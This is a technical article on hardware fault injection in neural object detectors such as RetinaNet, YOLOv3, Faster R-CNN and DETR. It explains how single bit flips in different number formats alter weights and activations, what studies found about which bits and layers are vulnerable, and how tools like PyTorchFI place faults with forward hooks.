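# Fault injection in object detectors: how errors in particular layers change what is detected

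## Object detectors and the idea of a fault-injection experiment

An object detector is a program that locates and classifies the objects in an image. For a street scene, it outputs a list of rectangles around cars, pedestrians and traffic signs, each with a class name and a score between 0 and 1 that users read as confidence. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer combines incoming numbers with learned parameters, called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Automated driving, medical image analysis and traffic surveillance use object detectors.

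Fault injection tests how hardware errors affect the detections of such a network. An experimenter corrupts a chosen number inside the network, usually by flipping one of its bits, and compares the detections with those from an undisturbed run. Repeating this many times shows which layers can tolerate an error without changing the detections, and in which layers an error makes the network detect a car that isn't there or miss a pedestrian.

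### From a street image to a list of boxes

RetinaNet's deliberately simple layout makes it the easiest detector to follow from image to boxes. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) describe each of its parts in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*.

A photograph from a car's front camera first enters the detector's backbone, a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3, across its input to produce feature maps, which are grids of values with many channels. Early maps are fine-grained and respond to edges and textures, while later ones are coarser and respond to larger patterns such as a wheel or a torso.

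The neck combines these maps across scales. In RetinaNet it is a feature pyramid with five levels of 256 channels each. The finest level has one position for every 8 pixels of the image in each direction, the coarsest one for every 128, so that a distant pedestrian falls to the fine levels and a truck directly ahead to the coarse ones. (Lin and colleagues count the pyramid as part of the backbone; "neck" is later usage.)

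The head turns the pyramid into candidate boxes. At every position it starts from nine anchors, which are template boxes of three sizes and three proportions. One small subnetwork computes a probability for every class at each anchor, and another computes four offsets that shift and stretch the anchor toward a nearby object. A single image produces roughly 100,000 candidates, nearly all of them background such as road, wall or sky.

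Ordinary program code then filters the candidates. It discards those that score below 0.05, keeps at most 1,000 per pyramid level, and removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several overlap heavily. This filtering explains why many faults have no visible effect. A fault that raises the score of a patch of empty road from 0.01 to 0.03 doesn't change the output, but one that raises it to 0.9 can make the detector report an object that isn't there.

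### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, which means that its head scores a dense grid of candidates in a single pass. YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), the other one-stage design that recurs in fault-injection work, has a backbone with 53 convolutional layers, Darknet-53. It predicts boxes on three grids of increasing fineness, with three boxes per grid cell, which gives 6,300 candidates for an image of 320 by 320 pixels. Each candidate consists of 85 numbers: four for the box, one "objectness" score for whether it contains an object, and 80 class scores. The detector converts its raw outputs $t_x$ and $t_w$ into a horizontal centre $b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x$ and a width $b_w = p_w e^{t_w}$, where $c_x$ is the position of the grid cell, $p_w$ is the width of the anchor and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Height and vertical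 position work the same way. Even a large error in $t_x$ can therefore move the centre only within its cell, but a large error in $t_w$ can stretch the box across the whole image.

Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage detector, first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) slide a small region proposal network over the backbone's last feature map. At each of about 2,400 positions, the network computes an objectness score and box offsets for nine anchors, which gives about 21,600 candidates. A few hundred of the best (300 in the paper's results) go on to the second stage, which uses the same feature map to assign a class to each region and refine its box. Most candidates are therefore discarded before they are classified. An error in the backbone reaches both stages because both use its feature map.

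*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, the first detector in the transformer family. DETR keeps a convolutional backbone but replaces the grid of anchors with a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, describes these queries as slots that the model fills with objects. The model can output no more objects than it has queries, and surplus slots receive the label "no object". An encoder first refines the image features. A decoder, typically six layers deep according to *DETRDistill* (2022), then uses attention, which mixes information from many positions at once, to relate the queries to one another and to the image. Because training pairs every real object with exactly one query, DETR needs neither anchors nor duplicate removal, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). The original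 DETR was slow to train and weak on small objects, and fault-injection studies mostly use improved descendants such as DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR.

### When a box counts as correct

A box is four numbers, for instance the coordinates of its centre plus its width and height, and it practically never coincides to the pixel with the rectangle that a human annotator drew. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

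$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels sits 25 pixels to the right of a true box of the same size, the two share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, which gives an IoU of 0.6. At 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. A common threshold for a match is 0.5, which is looser than it sounds. Redmon and Farhadi cite a finding that people find it surprisingly hard to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.

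A detection that sufficiently overlaps an annotated object and has the right class is a true positive. A detection that matches no annotated object is a false positive, or ghost object, and an annotated object that no detection matches is a false negative, or missed object. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, one of the main fault-injection studies of detectors, pair boxes with objects in each image to get the best overall match. Under their rule, a box in the right place with the wrong class counts as both a false positive and a miss. They also allow a looser version that ignores class, reasoning that a vehicle can still respond sensibly to an obstacle if only its type is uncertain.

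### Where hardware faults come from

Chips store weights and activations as patterns of bits, which physical disturbances can change. Qutub and colleagues list cosmic neutrons and leakage currents as causes, and Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) add ageing chips, manufacturing variation and heat in *Global Clipper*. Many of these faults are transient. A bit flips and one inference goes wrong, but the next fetch from memory brings back the correct value. Others are permanent, such as a bit stuck at 1, and can distort every frame of a video. The effect also depends on whether the fault hits a weight or an activation. A weight fault corrupts a learned parameter and every computation that uses it until the correct value is restored. An activation fault, which many papers call a "neuron fault", corrupts one intermediate value in one inference.

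*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. In a detector, a flipped bit is a fault, and the resulting wrong number in a feature map is an error. A pedestrian missing from the output may be a failure if the rest of the vehicle does not compensate.

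Error-correcting memory is designed to stop this chain early. It stores extra check bits beside the data, which the widely used SECDED codes use to correct any single flipped bit in a word and to detect, but not correct, two. The protection adds expense and uses chip resources, so designers apply it selectively. Syed and colleagues report that it is common in high-end server processors, less common in graphics processors, and absent from the multiply-accumulate units that do the arithmetic in neural-network accelerators. Error-correcting memory does not catch errors made in these units, because it generates valid check bits for whatever product it receives, including a wrong one.

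It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Syed and colleagues repeat an earlier estimate that a 100-core system with 16-nanometre transistors may fail every 1.5 hours from transient errors, known as soft errors. That rate is for a whole processor and does not show how many of those failures would move a bounding box.

### The experiment in five steps

*TreeFI* (2026), a paper on efficient sampling of faults, notes that the effect of a fault depends on where and when it occurs. Researchers therefore cause faults deliberately instead of waiting for them.

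1. Run the intact model on an image and store the boxes, classes and scores. This is the fault-free run, the reference for everything after it.
2. Choose a site: a layer, one value in that layer and one bit of that value. The choice may be random over the whole network, or random within a single layer that the experimenter wants to study.
3. Corrupt the value. A weight can change before the image enters the network; an activation exists only during the run, so the tool has to step in just after the layer has computed it.
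4. Run the same model on the same image with the corruption in place and store the new detections.
5. Compare the two lists, restore the correct value and start again with another site.

A single repetition reveals little, so the campaigns are large. Qutub and colleagues injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into activations and, separately, into weights, using 1,000 images from each dataset. Syed and colleagues ran about 3.3 million inferences on two transformer and two convolutional detectors, with 10,000 for each targeted layer. They used PyTorchALFI. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) presents this tool, which lets the experimenter set the number, type and location of faults in a configuration file and records enough to reproduce the fault conditions for a single image.

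Every fault-injection campaign uses a fault model, which specifies what is corrupted, how, how often and for how long. The most common choice is a single flipped bit per run. *TreeFI* also uses this model but acknowledges that real faults may hit several bits at once or cluster in space and time, and that modelling this would require detailed knowledge of the hardware.

### Judging the outcome

The comparison in the fifth step has three possible results. Often the detections do not change, and the fault is benign. In silent data corruption (SDC), the detections change without any sign of an error during the run. In a detectable uncorrectable error (DUE), there is a visible sign, typically a value that has become infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Qutub and colleagues regard a DUE as usually less critical than an SDC because a system that checks for such values can discard the frame. In their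 experiments, a single bit flip silently corrupted between 0.4% and 4.2% of image inferences, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the flip hit an activation or a weight.

To see whether a fault changed an image classifier's output, one only has to compare the label before with the label after. A detector returns a whole set of boxes, and one fault can alter some of them and leave their neighbours intact. In two examples from Qutub and colleagues, each caused by one flipped activation bit in a street scene, YOLOv3 detected several ghost objects directly in front of the car, while Faster R-CNN lost every detection. Many cases are less severe, such as a parked car lost at the edge of the picture or a score that drops from 0.8 to 0.7. Researchers disagree about which changes count as harmful. Qutub and colleagues count any change in an image's number of false or missed boxes, and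 they base their measure, IVMOD, on this. They criticise earlier work for pooling the objects of all images, as average precision, the standard accuracy score, also does. They also mention another study of YOLOv3 that treated changes in confidence scores as tolerable. Because studies define silent data corruption (SDC) differently, two published rates may not measure the same thing.

The fault-free reference run also contains errors. The intact detector misses some objects and reports others that are not there, and a fault occasionally corrects one of these mistakes. The rule of Qutub and colleagues counts such a correction as an SDC, because it measures deviation from the fault-free run and not harm.

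### Corrupted networks and corrupted images

Some recent work uses "fault injection" to mean changing the image while leaving the network intact. *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) uses a language model to write descriptions of fog, glare, motion blur and camera failure, and an image generator to render them into pictures from a small robot. Three YOLO detectors still found, on average, 89% to 92% of the objects they had found in the clean images. A companion paper, *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026), applies the method to lane following. Possenti and colleagues offer 94 routines that degrade camera, LiDAR and radar data, and say they use "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does, to include weather.

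Tests on corrupted images, such as those with added fog, are useful for measuring robustness, but they cannot rank layers. Fog changes the input to the first layer and therefore the values in every later layer, so its effect on detection cannot be traced to one layer. The results also cannot be compared directly with those of bit-flip experiments, because a figure of 90% of objects retained under fog counts objects, while an SDC rate of 2% under bit flips counts images. Qutub and colleagues also assign corrupted images to the study of adverse inputs, although they acknowledge the borderline case of a hardware fault that corrupts an image stored in memory.

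A single test bench can run both sensor-fault and computing-fault experiments, as long as it keeps them separate. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) runs driving software on an embedded NVIDIA board connected to a simulator. It injects sensor faults by delaying camera frames or shifting the assumed position of a sensor, and computing faults by flipping bits in CPU and GPU registers and letting the errors spread through later calculations.

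## How a flipped bit changes a stored number

Flipping one bit can change a weight by less than a millionth of its value or multiply it by more than 10^38. The effect depends on the bit's position, the number format, and the original value. Most fault-injection experiments on detectors use the 32-bit floating-point format (FP32) of the IEEE 754 standard, the default in common deep-learning software. Deployed detectors often use shorter formats, where the same fault has different effects.

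### Worked flips in a 32-bit number

FP32 works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign $s$, eight bits hold an exponent $e$ between 0 and 255, and 23 bits hold a fraction $m$ between 0 and 1, called the mantissa. Together they encode the number

$$x = (-1)^s \times (1+m) \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

Two exponent values have special meanings. If all eight exponent bits are 1, the number is infinity when $m$ is zero and NaN otherwise. If all eight are 0, the leading 1 in the formula is dropped so that the format can represent zero and magnitudes below about 10^-38.

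The exponent bits are worth 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Switching on the bit worth 128 therefore multiplies a number by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, unless the result is one of the special cases.

A typical weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2^-5, so its stored exponent is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 250, and the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10^37. An activation of 1.5 has the stored exponent 127, or 01111111. The same flip fills the exponent with ones and produces NaN. An activation of 3.0 has the stored exponent 128, or 10000000, and the same flip clears it, which leaves a number that is practically zero. But the next exponent bit of 3.0 is 0, and flipping it raises the activation to about 5.5 × 10^19.

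| Flipped bit | Weight 0.05 | Activation 1.5 | Activation 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.05 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 1.7 × 10^37 | NaN | 5.9 × 10^-39 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 2.7 × 10^-21 | 8.1 × 10^-20 | 5.5 × 10^19 |
| Exponent bit worth 32 | 1.2 × 10^-11 | 3.5 × 10^-10 | 1.3 × 10^10 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.034 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

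For numbers with a magnitude below 2, the top exponent bit is always 0, and flipping it makes the number enormous or invalid. For magnitudes of 2 or more, the top bit is 1, and the dangerous flips are in the lower exponent bits. A mantissa flip can add at most half of the number's value or remove at most a third.

### Which bits damage detections

Qutub and colleagues sorted their results by bit position, and the table explains most of what they found. Mantissa flips had no relevant effect on any of their detectors. Neither did flips from 1 to 0, because they do not create large values. The next layer adds up many activations, so one that drops to zero removes only a single term, whereas one of 10^19 makes all the others negligible.

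Almost all damaging weight faults were flips of the top exponent bit. Trained weights cluster around zero, where that bit is 0 and most of the next few bits are already 1. Flipping any other single bit in a weight of 0.05 can raise it to at most 0.8. Activations span a wider range and many exceed 2, so activation faults in any of the three highest exponent bits created ghost objects.

About 0.9% of the activation injections into YOLOv3 produced NaN or infinite values. The rate was at most about 0.1% for activation injections into RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and for all weight injections. Qutub and colleagues conclude that YOLOv3 produces more activations that are one bit flip away from an exponent of all ones. At ordinary magnitudes, these are values from 1 up to but not including 2. Small weights are rarely one flip away because their exponents have at least one 0 besides the top bit.

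When such a flip silently corrupted an image, some models lost up to 90% of their correct detections for the relevant bit positions. The average loss was about 47% for the high exponent bits, including the top one. Flips in lower exponent bits also caused some missed objects. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 32 (3.1%), so the overall corruption rate can be only a few percent even if flipping that bit almost always causes corruption.

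Other experiments have also linked harmful errors to the exponent. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) forced single weight bits of the small detector Tiny YOLO to 0 or 1, with about 112,000 faults across 12 layers. They called a fault unsafe if it changed the number of detected objects or their labels, or moved the top-ranked box by more than 5%. Every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. They tested only seven images, so the result is stronger evidence of which bits cause damage than of how often damage would occur in varied traffic scenes.

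*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) tests the arithmetic more directly, using a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, for driving scenes. The study injected 155,000 single-bit flips into the network's parameters. The most sensitive parameters were the factors by which batch normalization, a rescaling step after a convolution, multiplies each channel. Nearly all these factors were between 0.1 and 2, and flipping the top exponent bit turned them into NaN, infinity or numbers near the upper limit of the format. In one layer of a compressed version of the network, some factors were between 2 and 3. In that layer, flips of the top exponent bit caused fewer errors and flips of the next four bits caused more, as expected from the number format.

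In a preliminary round of the same study, flips of the sign bit and of the highest mantissa bits sometimes changed the output significantly, so mantissa bits are not always harmless. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues counted any pixel that changed class as an error, which is a much stricter test than checking whether a box appeared or disappeared. Mantissa flips also alter the numbers inside a detector, but the score threshold and the tolerance of IoU matching hide most small changes.

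The effect of a flipped bit also depends on the number's sign, because the activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a fault makes a positive bias (a constant that a layer adds to each channel) enormous, the error passes through ReLU, whereas an enormous negative bias only sets its channel to zero. In the segmentation network, layers with a larger share of positive biases had higher error rates.

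Bit position alone is a poor guide to how severe an error will be. *TreeFI* reports 65,536 flips at each of two bit positions in one layer of a small image classifier. Flipping the same bit barely affected accuracy for some ranges of activations and sharply reduced it for others. A layer's vulnerability to bit flips therefore depends partly on the numbers it contains, which retraining or rescaling the network can change.

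### Shorter floating-point formats

Many deployed networks use 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. One such format, BF16, keeps the sign, the eight exponent bits and the first seven mantissa bits of FP32. Flipping the top exponent bit therefore still changes the weight of 0.05 to about 1.7 × 10^37. Qutub and colleagues argue that their conclusions carry over to BF16 because the discarded mantissa bits did not matter. This is plausible for the severity of a fault but not for its probability, because a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit when it is one of 16 bits instead of one of 32.

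The other common 16-bit format, FP16, has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between training and deployment, found that converting a network from FP32 to FP16 normally causes negligible error. FP16's shorter exponent also limits how much a flip can enlarge a value, since the largest finite number is 65,504. Flipping the top exponent bit raises the weight of 0.05 only to about 3,300, but still turns an activation of 1.5 into NaN.

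*MPGemmFI* (2023) compared these formats by injecting faults into the matrix multiplications of five networks, none of them a detector. BF16 was on average 3.97 times less resilient than FP16 and 3.11 times less resilient than TF32, an NVIDIA format that has eight exponent bits like BF16 but ten mantissa bits. Because BF16 and TF32 have the same exponent width, exponent width alone cannot explain BF16's lower resilience.

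For detectors, the available comparison is between FP16 and FP32. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that single-bit flips changed the output of YOLOv3 on an NVIDIA Volta GPU in 9.3% of injections with FP16 and 2.9% with FP32. A random flip is twice as likely to hit a given exponent bit in FP16, which has half as many bits, and this would account for part of the gap. The format made less difference when the study combined all its fault types, including random values written across a group of GPU threads, with rates of 27.6% for FP16 and 25.7% for FP32.

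### Eight-bit integers

Quantization replaces floating-point numbers with integers, usually eight bits long (INT8), that share a step size. The reconstructed weight is $\hat{w} = S(w - Z)$, where $w$ is the stored integer, $S$ is the step size and $Z$ is an offset that can be zero. With a step size of 0.02 and no offset, the integer 3 represents a weight of 0.06. The top bit is worth −128, so flipping it changes the integer to −125 and the weight to −2.50. This change of 2.56 is the largest error a single flip can cause at this step size. No INT8 bit pattern represents NaN or infinity.

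Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, turn this limit into a formula. If every bit of a $B$-bit weight flips independently with a small probability $p$, the expected squared error in a neuron's weighted sum is approximately

$$E\big[(y'-y)^2\big] \approx p\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\,S^2\sum_i x_i^2$$

where the $x_i$ are the neuron's inputs and $S$ and $Z$ are intact. For eight bits, the fraction equals 21,845, of which the top bit contributes 16,384, or 75%. Integers thus also have a most dangerous bit, but its effect is an addition of fixed size. In a floating-point number, flipping the exponent bit worth $2^j$ multiplies or divides by $2^{2^j}$.

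Besides its weights, a quantized layer stores their shared step $S$, usually as a floating-point number. A flip in the step's exponent rescales every weight in the layer at once. Bacellar and colleagues call this failure rare but potentially catastrophic. In a layer with 3 by 3 filters and 256 channels in and out, a 32-bit step and an 8-bit offset make up about one in 118,000 of the parameter bits, so a campaign that flips bits at random would almost never test this case.

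Sums and biases usually need 32 bits. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the hardware multiplies 8-bit inputs and weights, adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator, and clamps the result to 8 bits. A sum that is far too large or too small therefore leaves the layer as the largest or smallest 8-bit value. A wrong bias can still cause considerable harm because the layer adds it at every position of the feature map. In the quantized version of their segmentation network, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that weight flips had little effect outside the first layer, while flips in the high bits of the 32-bit biases caused most errors.

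Bounded errors can still add up to a failure. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) lists earlier attacks on image classifiers in which flipping one well-chosen bit removed over 90% of an FP32 network's accuracy, while flipping about 13 chosen bits reduced the accuracy of integer networks to near zero. Random flips are far less effective than chosen ones, but the comparison shows that INT8 makes failure harder to cause without preventing it.

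*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) flipped bits in the INT8 weights of vision transformers and measured their classification accuracy on ImageNet. The share of flipped bits that a model tolerated without losing accuracy differed by several orders of magnitude between models, so the INT8 format alone does not determine how robust a model is. Larger models with smaller image patches tended to tolerate more. It is uncertain how far these thresholds apply to transformer detectors, because an error can shift or remove a box in cases where it would not change a single class label.

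No number format protects the circuit that does the computing. Brown (2026), in *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, injected faults into a programmable chip's configuration memory, whose bits determine how the circuit is wired. Up to 9% of these faults made the system hang or silently corrupted its output.

### Many flips and stuck bits

Experiments with more than one flip usually use a bit error rate (BER), which is the probability that any given bit flips or, in some studies, the share of bits flipped. At a given BER, models that occupy more memory have more faults. The 12 layers of Tiny YOLO that Ruospo and colleagues tested contain about 8.8 million weights, or 282 million bits in FP32. A BER of 10^-6 means about 280 flips in that network, roughly nine of them in a top exponent bit. With INT8 weights, the same BER means about 70 flips, none of which can produce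 a weight of 10^37. A comparison of formats at equal BER therefore reflects both the smaller number of faults in INT8 and the smaller errors they cause.

It is also hard to infer the effect of a single fault from results at a given BER. If one flip has a 2% chance of changing the detections and flips act independently, 100 flips have an 87% chance of changing them. Accuracy curves therefore stay flat over a range of low error rates and then fall steeply.

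Whether hundreds of simultaneous flips are realistic depends on the environment. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected up to 2,000 flips at once into their INT8 network of 31 million parameters and estimated that it would accumulate 1,000 upsets in 8.3 days. They assumed 20 failures in time (FIT) per megabit, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. At that rate, the whole network would have one upset in about 23 years, not the five per hour that they state. For a car at ground level, a single flip is the more natural assumption if radiation is the only cause. Higher error rates are more relevant to space, very low supply voltages or failing memory. Flips can also accumulate in weights that stay in memory for a long time. *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a tool that injects faults directly into the program on a small processor.

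A bit error rate (BER) is normally used on the assumption that bits fail independently. Bacellar and colleagues caution that their formulas are not exact when faults are correlated, as with a broken memory line. Such faults can make a distortion across a whole layer more likely.

A permanent stuck-at fault, which holds a bit at 0 or 1, has no effect while the correct bit has the same value. The top exponent bit of the weight 0.05 is already 0, so a fault that holds it at 0 changes nothing, while one that holds it at 1 turns the weight into 1.7 × 10^37 in every inference. An activation changes from image to image, so the same stuck bit can be harmless in one frame and destructive in the next. Qutub and colleagues therefore limited their video experiments to exponent bits stuck at 1 and rescaled the results to cover all 32 bits.

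## How a fault is placed in a chosen layer

A program places a fault in a chosen layer by interrupting the network there, changing one stored number and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. Many detector experiments do this in PyTorch, a deep-learning library that lets a program change a layer's output without editing the model's code.

### From a list of layers to a logged result

PyTorch networks consist of modules, each of which holds one layer or a group of layers. An experimenter can attach a forward hook to a module, which is a function that PyTorch calls every time the module finishes a computation. The hook can overwrite the module's output before the next layer receives it. *PyTorchFI*, by Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, considers two alternatives: adding an extra layer after every convolution, which would mean rebuilding each network, and changing PyTorch itself, which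 would require separate code for CPUs and GPUs and repairs after every new release. *MRFI* (2023) points out that replacing layers also requires knowing how their programmers implemented them. Hooks avoid these problems, and in tests on 19 networks, injecting a fault changed the running time by less than 10 milliseconds.

The tool first runs a dummy image through the model to list the layers and the shapes of their outputs, which determine the valid fault sites. For an 800 by 800 image, a layer of RetinaNet's neck with 256 channels and one position for every 8 pixels in each direction produces 2.56 million activations, or about 82 million bits in FP32. If the layer uses 3 by 3 filters on 256 input channels, it has 589,824 weights, or about 19 million bits. A larger image increases the number of activations but not the number of weights.

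Next, the tool draws a site, which consists of an image, layer, channel, row, column and bit for an activation, or a layer, output channel, input channel, filter position and bit for a weight. PyTorchALFI, which extends PyTorchFI, draws all sites before the first run and stores them in a matrix with one fault per column. According to *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, the number of columns is the product of the number of images, the number of passes through them and the number of faults per image. With one fault per image, a campaign of 50,000 faults on 1,000 images therefore needs 50 passes. Experimenters can reuse the matrix on a modified model to give it the same faults as the original.

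The draw also depends on which bits are eligible. Syed and colleagues considered only the nine highest bits of each 32-bit number, which hold the sign and the exponent. If flips in the other 23 bits were harmless, drawing from all 32 would lower the measured rate to 28% of its value. The choice of eligible bits affects comparisons between studies, but not comparisons between layers in the same study.

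The injection itself takes only a few lines. For an activation fault, the pseudocode is:

```
calls = 0

function hook(module, input, output):
    if calls == site.call:
        old = output[site.element]
        output[site.element] = flip_bit(old, site.bit)
        log(site, old, output[site.element])
    calls = calls + 1

handle = site.layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
try:
    faulty = model(image)
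finally:
    handle.remove()

check(calls == expected_calls)
compare(reference, faulty)
```

A weight fault needs no hook:

```
old = copy(layer.weight[element])
try:
    layer.weight[element] = flip_bit(old, bit)
    faulty = model(image)
finally:
    layer.weight[element] = old

check(checksum(model) == checksum_before)
compare(reference, faulty)
```

The `finally` block restores the correct weight even if the model crashes. PyTorchALFI can also keep a weight fault in place for a batch of images or a full pass through the dataset, which imitates an error that lasts until the system reloads the weights. Its log records the fault site, the values before and after the fault, the direction of the flip and any NaN or infinite values during the run, which is enough to separate SDCs from DUEs.

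### What the tools can reach

PyTorchFI injects faults into convolutions, and PyTorchALFI also supports fully connected (linear) layers. Neither tool covers batch normalization, whose scaling factors were the most sensitive parameters in the segmentation network of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues. A ranking of layers made with these tools can therefore omit a vulnerable component. The tools also do not cover the ordinary code that filters the boxes after the head. In the transformer detectors, Syed and colleagues targeted the linear layers of the self-attention blocks, but not the softmax step that turns attention scores into weights.

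A hook on a convolution receives the finished sums before they reach the activation function. Changing one of them imitates an error in the multiply-accumulate unit or in the register that holds its result. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot directly reproduce faults in individual registers and suggest approximating them with flips in one or several activations.

*Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) presents two tools for TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning library. InjectTF, for TensorFlow 1, corrupts the output of single operations such as additions and multiplications. InjectTF2, for TensorFlow 2, corrupts the output of whole layers. It stores the chosen layer's outputs for all images and reruns only the later layers, which saves time but can use 100 GB of memory. InjectTF2 supports only models whose layers form a single chain, so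 it does not work on detectors with a feature pyramid.

When Beyer and colleagues injected faults into the operations of a traffic-sign classifier, faults in additions did more damage than faults in multiplications, although the network contained fewer additions. They attribute this to the activation function, which was implemented as several operations ending in an addition. The relative damage from faults in each type of operation thus depends partly on how the software implements a layer.

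Instruction-level injectors work closer to the hardware. *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2022) describes two for NVIDIA GPUs. SASSIFI flips bits in the registers that GPU instructions use, but needs a specially compiled version of the program. NVBitFI adds its code while the program runs and does not need the source code. Such tools can corrupt a partial sum during a convolution, which a hook cannot. But they do not work with named layers, so the experimenter must work out which instructions belong to which layer. They can also be slow. One run of YOLOv3 under SASSIFI took about 15 minutes, so the 360,000 injections that Bolchini and colleagues wanted would have taken about ten years. They instead ran only the affected operation under SASSIFI and the rest of the network at normal speed, which took 92 hours.

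### Flips, random values, noise and spatial patterns

Besides flipping a bit, PyTorchFI can set a number to zero or replace it with a random one, by default between −1 and 1. For a weight of 0.05, the replacement is typically about ten times too large. Flipping a lower exponent bit can have a similar effect. But a random value in this range can never be 10^37 or NaN, so a campaign that uses such values omits the bit flips that damage detections most.

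Adding noise is milder still. In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the weights of YOLOP, a network that detects objects, drivable road and lane markings. The noise is proportional to the standard deviation of the weights in the affected tensor (an array with any number of dimensions), and the experimenter can increase it gradually. Munir acknowledges that the noise does not directly reproduce what happens in a transistor, and also offers bit flips for comparison.

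These methods don't show which errors a hardware fault produces in a feature map. To find out, Bolchini and colleagues used SASSIFI to flip single register bits during 11 operations from YOLOv3. About 38% of the flips changed the operation's output, producing 137,004 corrupted tensors. For most operations, 70% to 97% of the errors were smaller than 1. Divisions were the only operations in which many wrong values differed from the correct ones by exactly one bit. A flipped register bit therefore often produces a wrong but ordinary-looking value in the feature map.

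The corrupted values also followed regular spatial patterns. A GPU divides a convolution among threads that share data, so one error can spread to many outputs. The table gives the share of corrupted tensors with each pattern, as a range over three convolutions and a single figure for batch normalization.

| Pattern | Corrupted values | Convolutions | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | One value | 40.9–50.5% | 77.8% |
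| Same row | All or part of one row in one channel | 12.4–18.7% | 2.5% |
| Bullet wake | The same position in several or all channels | 20.6–32.9% | 12.7% |
| Shattered glass | A bullet wake that also spreads along a row in one or more channels | 11.5–16.2% | 1.1% |
| Irregular | No recognisable pattern | 0.2–1.8% | 4.1% |

Single-value injection therefore covers only about half of the convolution errors in this experiment. A bullet wake can be particularly harmful in a detector. In an output layer of YOLOv3, for example, it could corrupt all 255 numbers at one grid cell, which would affect all three of the cell's boxes.

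CLASSES, a simulator built by Bolchini and colleagues, draws patterns at these frequencies and writes them into the output of a TensorFlow operation. It also covers arithmetic outside the convolutions, such as the exponentials used to compute YOLOv3's box widths and heights. CLASSES and SASSIFI agreed in 98.7% of cases on whether the list of detected objects changed. This supports using the patterns in place of the slower simulation, but does not test them against physical faults. Because every CLASSES run starts with a corrupted tensor, its failure rates are not directly comparable with rates per flipped bit. With the mix of operations in this experiment, a failure rate of 10% per corrupted tensor would correspond to about 3.8% per flipped register bit.

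Munir rearranges each weight tensor into a table and applies the same four patterns, plus a column pattern, to the stored weights. A layer with 32 filters, 12 input channels and 3 by 3 positions becomes a table of 32 rows and 108 columns. Each row contains all the weights of one filter, so a row fault can distort a whole output channel. Each column contains the weight at the same place in every filter. Row and shattered-glass faults did considerably more damage than single-point faults. But Bolchini and colleagues found their patterns in the outputs of operations and assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, so their measurements do not show that errors in stored weights form the same shapes.

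### Traps in detectors and how to check for them

RetinaNet applies the same head layers to all five levels of its feature pyramid, so PyTorch calls a hook on one of these layers five times per image. If the hook injects a fault every time, the run contains five faults although the log lists one. The run may also crash if the chosen position exists on the finest level but not on the coarser ones. The pseudocode above uses a call number to avoid both problems. The dummy run shows how many calls to expect, and a different number during an injection means something is wrong.

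Choosing among the five calls, one per level, with equal probability under-samples the finest level, which has about 75% of all positions in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image but would receive only 20% of the faults. Drawing from the positions of all levels together avoids this bias. A weight fault in the same layer, by contrast, should affect all five levels because they use the same stored weight.

Beyer and colleagues saw a similar effect with InjectTF, which could flip a bit each time the selected operation occurred. They say accuracy fell more than in their layer experiments partly because a single run could contain several faults.

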